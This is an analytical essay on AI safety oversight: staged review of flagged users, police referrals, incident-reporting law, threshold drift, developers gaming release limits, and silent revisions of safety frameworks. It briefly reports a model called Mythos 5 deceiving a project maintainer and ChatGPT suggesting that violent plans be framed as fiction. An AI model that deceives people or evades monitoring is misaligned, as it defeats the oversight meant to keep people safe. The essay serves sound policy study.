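In June 2025, the account was one of many that OpenAI's filters had flagged, though knowing how the case ended makes it hard to see why the company didn't call the police. Suppose that 10 of the example assistant's 100 million users are planning serious violence, and that an automatic filter catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. On average, it will flag 9.9 of the 10, along with about 100,000 people who aren't planning anything, so only about one in 10,000 flagged users is planning serious violence.

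The filter is very good, but the people it is looking for are extremely rare. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a flagged user is real:

odds after the flag = odds before × (share of real cases flagged / share of other users flagged)

Here the odds that a user is a real case are 1 to 10 million before a flag. The filter flags 99% of real cases and 0.1% of other users, so a flag multiplies those odds by 0.99/0.001, or 990, to about 1 to 10,000. A better filter would help, but for half its flags to be real, it would have to wrongly flag only about one user in 10 million.

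Adding stages of review is more practical, and OpenAI already does this. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, people review automated flags in context and can dismiss a case or escalate it for more detailed review. The rates in this table are invented, but they show how quickly the numbers can change.

| Stage | Keeps, of real cases | Keeps, of false alarms | Real cases left | False alarms left | Share that are real |
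|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic filter | 99% | 0.1% of other users | 9.9 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI model reads the user's recent conversations | 95% | 2% | 9.4 | 2,000 | 1 in 210 |
| Trained person reads them | 90% | 5% | 8.5 | 100 | 1 in 13 |
| Specialists in violence discuss the case | 90% | 20% | 7.6 | 20 | About 1 in 4 |

Each stage multiplies the odds again, and the company refers about 28 people instead of 100,000. The work is also manageable, because at half an hour per user, reading the conversations of 2,000 users takes 1,000 hours. Reading those of 100,000 users would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working full-time for a year.

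But every stage misses some real cases. The filter alone misses 0.1 of the 10, while the four stages together miss 2.4. Real stages would probably do worse than the table suggests because they tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both the filter and the human reviewers may mistake a novelist's convincing murder scene for a real plan, or believe a murderer who claims to be writing a novel. According to *Mother Jones*, ChatGPT has suggested presenting violent scenarios as fiction.

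Nobody knows the real rates either. A company can estimate what share of its flags are false by investigating a sample, but it usually learns about missed cases through news reports.

### How many wrongful referrals a life is worth

The table can also help a company decide which stage to stop at. Suppose telling the police about a real case saves one life on average. Referring the 28 people left after the last stage would then save 7.6 lives and wrongly refer 20 people, or fewer than three per life saved. If the company skipped the specialists and referred everyone the trained readers had kept, it would save another 0.8 lives and wrongly refer another 80 people, or about 95 per extra life.

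Skipping the trained readers as well as the specialists would cause about 2,000 wrongful referrals for each extra life saved, and sending the police every flag would cause about 200,000. Someone willing to accept up to 1,000 wrongful referrals to save a life should therefore skip the specialists but keep the trained readers. Loosening a threshold can be right even if nearly all the additional referrals are mistakes.

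For some people, a wrongful referral means an awkward conversation at the door, but armed police sometimes kill people in a mental health crisis. If one wrongful visit in 10,000 ended in a death, sending police to all 100,000 people would kill about ten, roughly as many as it saved.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The public evidence doesn't show whether the referral saved the child's life or led to the detention of an innocent man.

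In a post of 30 October 2026, OpenAI cited the Brazilian case and disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. It said these were helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo points out, OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals had led to arrests or charges. Readers therefore can't tell from the total whether the looser criteria led to more referrals, or how many of those were justified.

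OpenAI makes few referrals for the size of its service. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rate, the example assistant would make about 22 referrals a quarter. If a wrongful referral is usually no worse than an awkward conversation, OpenAI may still be too cautious about making them, though nobody outside the company has the data to tell.

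### Privacy and the options short of the police

Staged review intrudes on users' privacy even when nobody calls the police. In the example, people read the conversations of about 2,000 users, all but nine of whom are planning nothing. Some users have already objected to human review. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action alleging that outside firms review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. Some people have violent thoughts that frighten them and that they would never act on, and they may stop asking anyone for help if they expect a police visit.

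A company could reduce the intrusion by hiding users' names until it decides to refer someone. Showing reviewers only the alarming messages would also protect privacy but make mistakes more likely. A message about poisoning a husband looks very different if the previous one asked for the plot of a detective story. The Brazilian lawyer's complaint is about this kind of missing context.

Companies can also take less drastic steps than calling the police, such as ending the conversation, directing the user to a crisis line, or contacting someone the user has chosen beforehand. These steps do little harm when the flag is false, so a company can take them on much weaker evidence.

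Whether to ban the user is less clear. A ban stops the chatbot from helping with an attack, at least for a while, but it also removes the company's best view of what the person is planning. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened another account after being banned. If a company bans a user over concerns about violence but doesn't make a referral, it should have to record why.

Companies already report suspected child abuse far more often than they refer users to the police for violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearinghouse, in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, some 300 times the number of police referrals for violence, though one user can be the subject of several reports. The difference is partly because American companies must by law report apparent child abuse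 material when they find it. The evidence is also clearer, because an abusive image is itself illegal, while a violent message is only a clue to what someone might do.

NCMEC reviews the reports before sending them to the police. A similar body for threats of violence would add another review outside the company, by people who see cases from many companies. They could notice that a user banned from one chatbot was now asking another about guns. The body would also hold a large collection of frightening conversations, mostly from harmless people, so it would need strict limits on how long it kept them.

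### Legal duties to report

Lawmakers have also decided that some AI events are serious enough to report after a single case. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires these reports for high-risk systems, and SB 53 requires them from developers of frontier models.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" |
| What counts | A system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; certain deception of the developer by a model |
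| Who receives the report | The authority in the country where it happened | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after the provider becomes aware | 15 days after the developer discovers it |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

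Both laws can require a report after a single case. One death is enough in the EU, and one injury is enough in California if a developer lost control of its model. The EU also sensibly requires a provider to report once a link between its system and the harm is reasonably likely, and lets it send an incomplete report first and add the details later. Drug regulators similarly start with a suspicion and then investigate.

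But the two laws leave large gaps. Article 73 will have little effect on the uses in Annex III until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". In California, most harms count under SB 53 only if they involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

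Neither law would have required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, even if both had been in force in June 2025 and had covered Canada. Nobody had been hurt yet, so there was no serious incident under the EU's definition. California's 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and a user's violent messages don't. Even after the shooting, the eight deaths would have been too few to count as harm from a catastrophic risk.

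Near misses mostly go unreported too. Under Article 73, an incident counts only if it led to one of the listed harms, so a failure that someone stops in time doesn't count. Under SB 53, the one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, provided it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

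That exception is narrow. In the GitHub incident, Mythos 5 deceived a project's maintainer, not its own developer, and did no real-world harm, so the event probably wouldn't have counted under either law. AISI and Anthropic published their investigations anyway, but another developer might have kept quiet.

EU aviation rules require pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers to report events that could have put an aircraft at significant risk, normally within 72 hours, even if everyone landed safely. If one in 100 such events ends in a crash, regulators who receive these reports get about 100 warnings for every crash. The rules also protect people who report their own honest mistakes, who would otherwise have good reason to hide them.

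For near misses, a short list like the European Medicines Agency's would work better in an AI law than a requirement to report every one. A chatbot with 52 billion conversations a year has near misses constantly, and reporting them all would overwhelm regulators. The list could include a model attacking a real system without permission, a model giving someone usable help with a pathogen after a safeguard failed, and police stopping a planned killing after a referral.

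Some of OpenAI's 200 referrals may belong in the last group. The company has promised a public report on violence prevention every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples and data on how well its safeguards work. It hasn't committed to publishing the number of mistaken referrals.

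## How thresholds drift and are gamed

After a disaster, OpenAI openly loosened its criteria for calling the police. Thresholds can also loosen without anyone deciding to loosen them, because examiners often judge each small increase separately and never look at the total. People who know where a threshold is can arrange to stay just below it.

### Errors that build up over several years

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) describes a company that records $20 too much in expenses every year. After five years, its books show $100 in debts that it doesn't owe. In each of the first four years, the managers judged that year's $20 immaterial and left it uncorrected.

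Suppose a company makes a $20 accounting error each year, and the errors accumulate on its balance sheet. The "rollover" method counts only the error that arose in the current year, so even in the fifth year it counts $20. The "iron curtain" method counts the whole error on the balance sheet at the end of the year. If the company's threshold were $50, the error would never exceed it under the rollover method, but would exceed it under the iron curtain method in the third year, when the total reached $60.

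Some companies that used the rollover method concluded they should leave such errors on the balance sheet forever, because removing them would distort the accounts for the year of the correction. In the example, correcting the full $100 in the fifth year would make that year's expenses $80 too low. If $80 is material, the staff want the company to correct the earlier years' figures instead, even though the error in each of those years was too small to matter.

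The iron curtain method has the opposite weakness. If the company corrected everything in the fifth year, its balance sheet would be right and the method would show no error, despite the $80 distortion in expenses. The method can also give the smaller number when the balance sheet is still wrong. In the staff's second example, a company records $110 of revenue a year too early, and the next year does the same with $50. The second year's revenue is then $60 too low, but the balance sheet is wrong by only $50. The staff therefore expect companies to use both methods and adjust the accounts if either one shows a material error.

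*Investors' Response to Revelations of Prior Uncorrected Misstatements* found that investors reacted badly when companies disclosed old uncorrected errors under this bulletin. The reaction was linked to whether the company's current auditor had let the error pass, so investors may have been worried about the auditor as well as the misstated amounts.

### Five releases under a 15% limit

An AI developer can make the rollover mistake with a harmful behaviour. Suppose the developer of the example assistant can release a new version only if the rate of self-harm conversations rises by less than 15%. The rate starts at one in a million, and each of the next five releases raises it by 10%.

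| Release | Rate per million | Rise since the last release | Rise since the start | Conversations a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | – | – | 52,000 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 10% | 10% | 57,200 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 10% | 21% | 62,900 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 10% | 33% | 69,200 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 10% | 46% | 76,100 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 10% | 61% | 83,700 |

Every release passes, but the rate ends 61% higher than it started, adding about 31,700 self-harm conversations a year. If the developer had measured the 15% limit against the original rate, it would have had to stop the second release. With a new version every three months, the same 10% growth per release would make the rate nearly seven times the original after five years (1.1^20 ≈ 6.7).

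The larger change is also much easier to detect. At the usual 5% significance level, an examiner would need to sample about 1.6 billion conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise, but only about 55 million from each to have the same chance of detecting a 61% rise. An examiner who compares only neighbouring versions might therefore report "no significant change" five times in a row.

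Comparing each release only with the starting rate has the same weakness as the iron curtain method. If one release halves the rate and the next doubles it, the comparison shows no change. But the second release added 26,000 self-harm conversations a year, and someone should find out why. An examiner should calculate the change from both the start and the previous release, just as companies calculate two figures under the 2006 bulletin.

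Neither figure accounts for growth in use. If the number of conversations doubled while the rate rose by 61%, the yearly count would be 3.2 times the original. The SEC staff described a similar oversight in their 1999 bulletin, when they rejected the argument that companies could follow an improper accounting practice if it was common in their industry. They said such a practice may have begun when there were too few transactions for it to matter, and then never changed as the transactions grew. Likewise, a developer that excused a fault when its chatbot had 10,000 users should reassess the fault when the chatbot has 100 million.

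### Marginal risk and rivals' models

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what a chosen baseline, such as existing models, already poses. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers use several baselines, including human performance, the world at some earlier date, the developer's own previous model and competitors' models. The last two baselines can rise with every release. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk from AI grows without anyone noticing.

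There is still a good case for marginal risk, because a developer can control only what its own model adds. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a developer that blocks the same help may inconvenience its honest users without making anyone safer. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that marginal risk is also generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much data.

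In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. But they want developers to state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. By that reasoning, the example assistant's limit should be a number of extra self-harm conversations instead of 15%.

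In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its internal rules that lets it adjust the safeguards it requires for its own models if another developer releases a model with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also promises to acknowledge the change publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Williams and colleagues found that, in October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred to rivals' models, explicitly or implicitly.

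OpenAI's conditions are sensible but hard to check. The company would have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, and developers keep some of their safeguards secret. Developers find it hard to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stricter safeguards without being sure that the model had passed the threshold for them.

Copying a careless rival can also do more harm than the rival did. Suppose the developer of a chatbot with 1% of the example assistant's traffic weakens its safeguards, and the rate of self-harm conversations doubles from one to two in a million. That adds 520 a year. If the assistant's developer does the same, it adds 52,000. The excuse that a rival is already careless is stronger when the threat is a criminal looking for one dangerous answer, who needs only one careless model. But criminals can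 also combine models with different strengths, so another careless model can still add risk.

Even an accurate figure for marginal risk can mislead. In an example adapted from the discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2%. Removing any one developer would lower it only to 96%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points.

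Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones, but usually to keep safety from getting worse. European transport regulators require a new system to pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Counting rivals' future models in the baseline would be even worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument about models already available. Some of these lack sufficient safeguards and can cause significant harm, so a developer that includes them all in its comparison can make almost any model look acceptable.

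### Staying just below the line on purpose

Developers can also game a limit on each release. A developer that expects an update to raise the self-harm rate by 30% could split the update into two that each raise the rate by 14% (1.14² is about 1.30), and both would pass.

Company managers have used the auditor's 5% in much the same way. In 1998 Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, complained that some companies deliberately recorded errors below a percentage ceiling and then called them immaterial. *Audit materiality and cost of debt*, by De Ines Anton and Nguyen, quotes him as asking, "why do they work so hard to create these errors?"

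The small company has a profit of 10 million and a threshold of 500,000. If its managers felt free to misstate profit by up to 450,000 in either direction, they could report anything from 9.55 million to 10.45 million. The SEC staff think investors would care about this practice even if each year's error was below the threshold, because managers could then choose how much to misstate every profit figure within that margin.

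Small deliberate errors can also be illegal. A separate part of US securities law requires companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", meaning enough detail to satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. An error can therefore break this rule without being material. An auditor who discovers such an illegal act must tell the managers and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. This applies even if another error cancels out the effect on profit.

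AI audits could use a similar pair of rules. One would set how large an error in a published figure must be to matter. The other would require accurate records of every test, so that a developer couldn't excuse a deliberate omission by saying it was small. This fits the rule that a finding's nature can raise its significance but never lower it.

Complete records matter because a developer can cheat while reporting only true scores. Suppose a developer may release a model only if it completes fewer than 20% of the tasks in a weapons test. The test has 100 tasks drawn at random from a large collection, and the model can do 21% of the collection. The model will score below 20% by luck about 36% of the time. A developer that ran five fresh versions of the test and reported only the lowest score would pass about 90% of the time.

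An examiner could also check whether scores cluster just below the limit. If ten scores are close to the limit and all ten are below it, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the cause may be innocent, since a developer might make genuine safety improvements until its model passes and then stop. The examiner would also need the scores of models that the developer held back, because without them the cluster would be very weak evidence of gaming.

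### How auditors set their own thresholds

An auditor can also loosen a threshold, and may be tempted to, because a higher one means less work. American auditors don't have to publish their thresholds, but Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements* (2019), studied those reported to the PCAOB during its inspections. The thresholds were related to income, revenue and assets, rather than simply being 5% of profit. The weight of each measure depended on the client, for example on how well it was performing.

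The researchers then worked out a normal range for each client and called a threshold "looser" if it was closer to the top of that range. Auditors with looser thresholds worked fewer hours, charged lower fees and proposed smaller corrections. They may have chosen looser thresholds for clients with few errors. But in extreme cases, looser thresholds also went with more restatements, in which a company has to correct accounts it has already published. This suggests some auditors set their thresholds too high and missed errors that mattered.

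Auditors can also raise a threshold by applying the same percentage to a larger profit figure. The FRC's *Communicating judgements on materiality and the scope of group audits*, a study of 396 UK audit reports from 2021, found that 46% of the reports on FTSE 100 companies based materiality on an adjusted profit, such as profit before exceptional items. If the small company's profit of 10 million came after 4 million of one-off costs, 5% of the adjusted profit would be 700,000 instead of 500,000. This may be reasonable, since one-off costs can make a normal business look weak, but readers who saw only "5%" would not notice the difference. Similarly, an AI developer could report failures per message instead of per conversation. With ten messages in each conversation, the reported rate could fall by nine-tenths without any change in the assistant.

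A lower threshold doesn't always mean a better audit. *FRC Quality Inspections and Materiality Judgment* examined listed UK companies between 2017 and 2022 and found that auditors lowered their thresholds after the regulator inspected them. The same offices also lowered thresholds on audits the regulator hadn't inspected. Audit quality didn't improve, a pattern the study calls "symbolic compliance". An AI auditor could likewise halve the tolerated rate of self-harm conversations, from one in a million to one in two million, without running any more tests. By the rule of three, the stricter limit requires 6 million tests without a failure, instead of 3 million.

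### Changes that developers don't announce

Developers can also change the frameworks that contain their thresholds. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much a reader could learn about such changes from the developer's own account. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with any changelogs and announcements. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of the developers, tracking 710 commitments.

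A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, who had to act, or what the developer would disclose. It counted as silent if someone who read only the developer's account of the revision wouldn't learn that the commitment had changed in that direction. Four of the twelve revisions, all by xAI, came with no account. The other eight contained 392 material changes.

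| What happened to the commitment | Material changes | Silent | Share silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 130 | 70% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 | 52% |
| Newly added | 151 | 94 | 62% |
| All | 392 | 252 | 64% |

In 134 of the 252 silent cases, the developer had mentioned the general subject but not the particular change. If those count as announced, the silent share falls to 30%.

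One of the changes removed a fixed baseline from Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research. The earlier version gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The next version referred only to "historical rates" and gave no multiple, though the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. If "historical" comes to include years in which AI had already accelerated research, a model will have to do more each year to reach the threshold.

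Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to just under half when the 173 new commitments are included. Zhu's definition of "material" is much broader than an auditor's, and many of the changes might not affect a reasonable reader's judgment of the developer.

The coding is another reason for caution. A Claude model did the first pass, Zhu decided the disputed cases, and no other human coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models checked a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but less closely on which ones the developers had announced. Their figures for the silent share of the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%, so the main result doesn't seem to depend on one model. A check by people, or by a model from a company whose framework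 isn't in the study, would be more convincing.

Zhu doesn't claim that developers hide changes on purpose. People who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook the details. But carelessness alone would not explain why, in seven of the eight revisions, developers left out weakenings more often than improvements. Whatever the cause, an auditor who checks a developer only against its current framework is applying the rollover method to promises, and will accept every earlier weakening as the new starting point.

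### Anthropic's pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, had the most material changes of any revision in Zhu's study. As GovAI explains, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

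Anthropic (2026) reported that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

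Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and now prioritised competitiveness and growth. It doubted that a company could meet the policy's later requirements alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

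Anthropic considered keeping the pause commitment but defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would never have to pause. It decided that this would undermine the policy's intent. Openly withdrawing the commitment serves readers better than keeping a meaningless promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

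That defence is fair, but it shows how little the commitment guaranteed. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, which is when rivals are likely to be moving fast. If the company can withdraw the promise because of its rivals, outsiders shouldn't count on it as a limit on risk. The argument about competitors also has the same weakness as the marginal-risk argument, since every developer can make it about all the others.

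Anthropic explained its main change at length but not all the smaller ones. Zhu counted 86 material changes in this revision, of which 58 were silent, or 27 by the more lenient standard. For example, Anthropic didn't mention removing a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic usually publishes a redline, a copy with every edit marked, but its list of versions shows none for 3.0.

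Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to report publicly on its models' risks every three to six months, and to set safety goals and openly grade its own progress on them. Outsiders should learn more than before, but the goals aren't binding.

### Published limits, fixed baselines and outside reviewers

UK auditors must publish their thresholds. In the FRC's study, virtually all reports disclosed performance materiality, and over 85% explained why the auditor had chosen a particular base, such as profit or revenue. Lenders seem to use this information. De Ines Anton and Nguyen collected 5,316 disclosures from the UK and Ireland between 2013 and 2020, and found that companies with unusually high thresholds paid more to borrow. Thresholds also tended to converge downwards over the same period. Lenders may have caused some of this shift, though other things also changed in those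 years.

Managers can learn from a published threshold how large an error they might get away with. This seems a minor drawback for AI, because developers already know their own limits. However, a criminal could benefit from knowing exactly what a filter blocks, so developers should publish the failure rate they tolerate and keep the test questions secret.

Fixed baselines would prevent most of the drift in the five-release example, but they go out of date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers don't consistently state which baseline they use. The pre-AI baseline shows how much risk AI has added in total, but it will become harder to measure as fewer people remember how to do the work without AI.

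A developer could report both, much as companies use both accounting methods. When it has to replace a baseline, it should publish results against both the old and new ones for at least one release. Readers could then link the two series and easily see when a sudden improvement came only from the change of baseline.

Existing rules on changelogs are too weak to stop silent revisions. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must provide a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. Neither the law nor the code requires developers to list every changed commitment. The silent share of changes did not fall after SB 53 took effect. It was 60% in the three revisions before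 and 67% in the five after, but eight revisions are too few to judge the law by.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, and would accept a redline instead of a list. In the one redlined revision Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while the written summaries omitted two. But a redline also shows trivial edits such as corrected commas, and readers have to work out which edits matter. A short list with a redline attached would be better. The list should also show how each threshold has changed since the first version, so that readers can see when small weakenings add up to a large one.

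Someone outside the company still has to check that it follows the framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a developer follows its own framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. They expect compliance reviews to make developers more careful, and cite research in which employees worked better when they expected an audit. Reviews also carry security risks. An insider from Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access customer data at the bank Capital One.

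In the most minimal compliance review that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm carries out the review and the developer discloses only that it took place, so the public learns almost nothing. Even a thorough compliance review can't detect a weak framework, because a developer can remove a commitment and still comply. Reviewers should therefore also judge whether the framework is adequate and compare it with every earlier version.

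Anthropic's new policy goes further than a compliance review in some respects. Its outside reviewers must be experts without major conflicts of interest, will see the risk reports with few or no redactions, and will publish their assessment of the company's reasoning. But the policy requires this review only under certain conditions, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models didn't yet meet them. Anthropic also appoints the reviewers, and those who hope to be hired again have some reason to accept a loose threshold. It would be safer for a regulator to appoint them.
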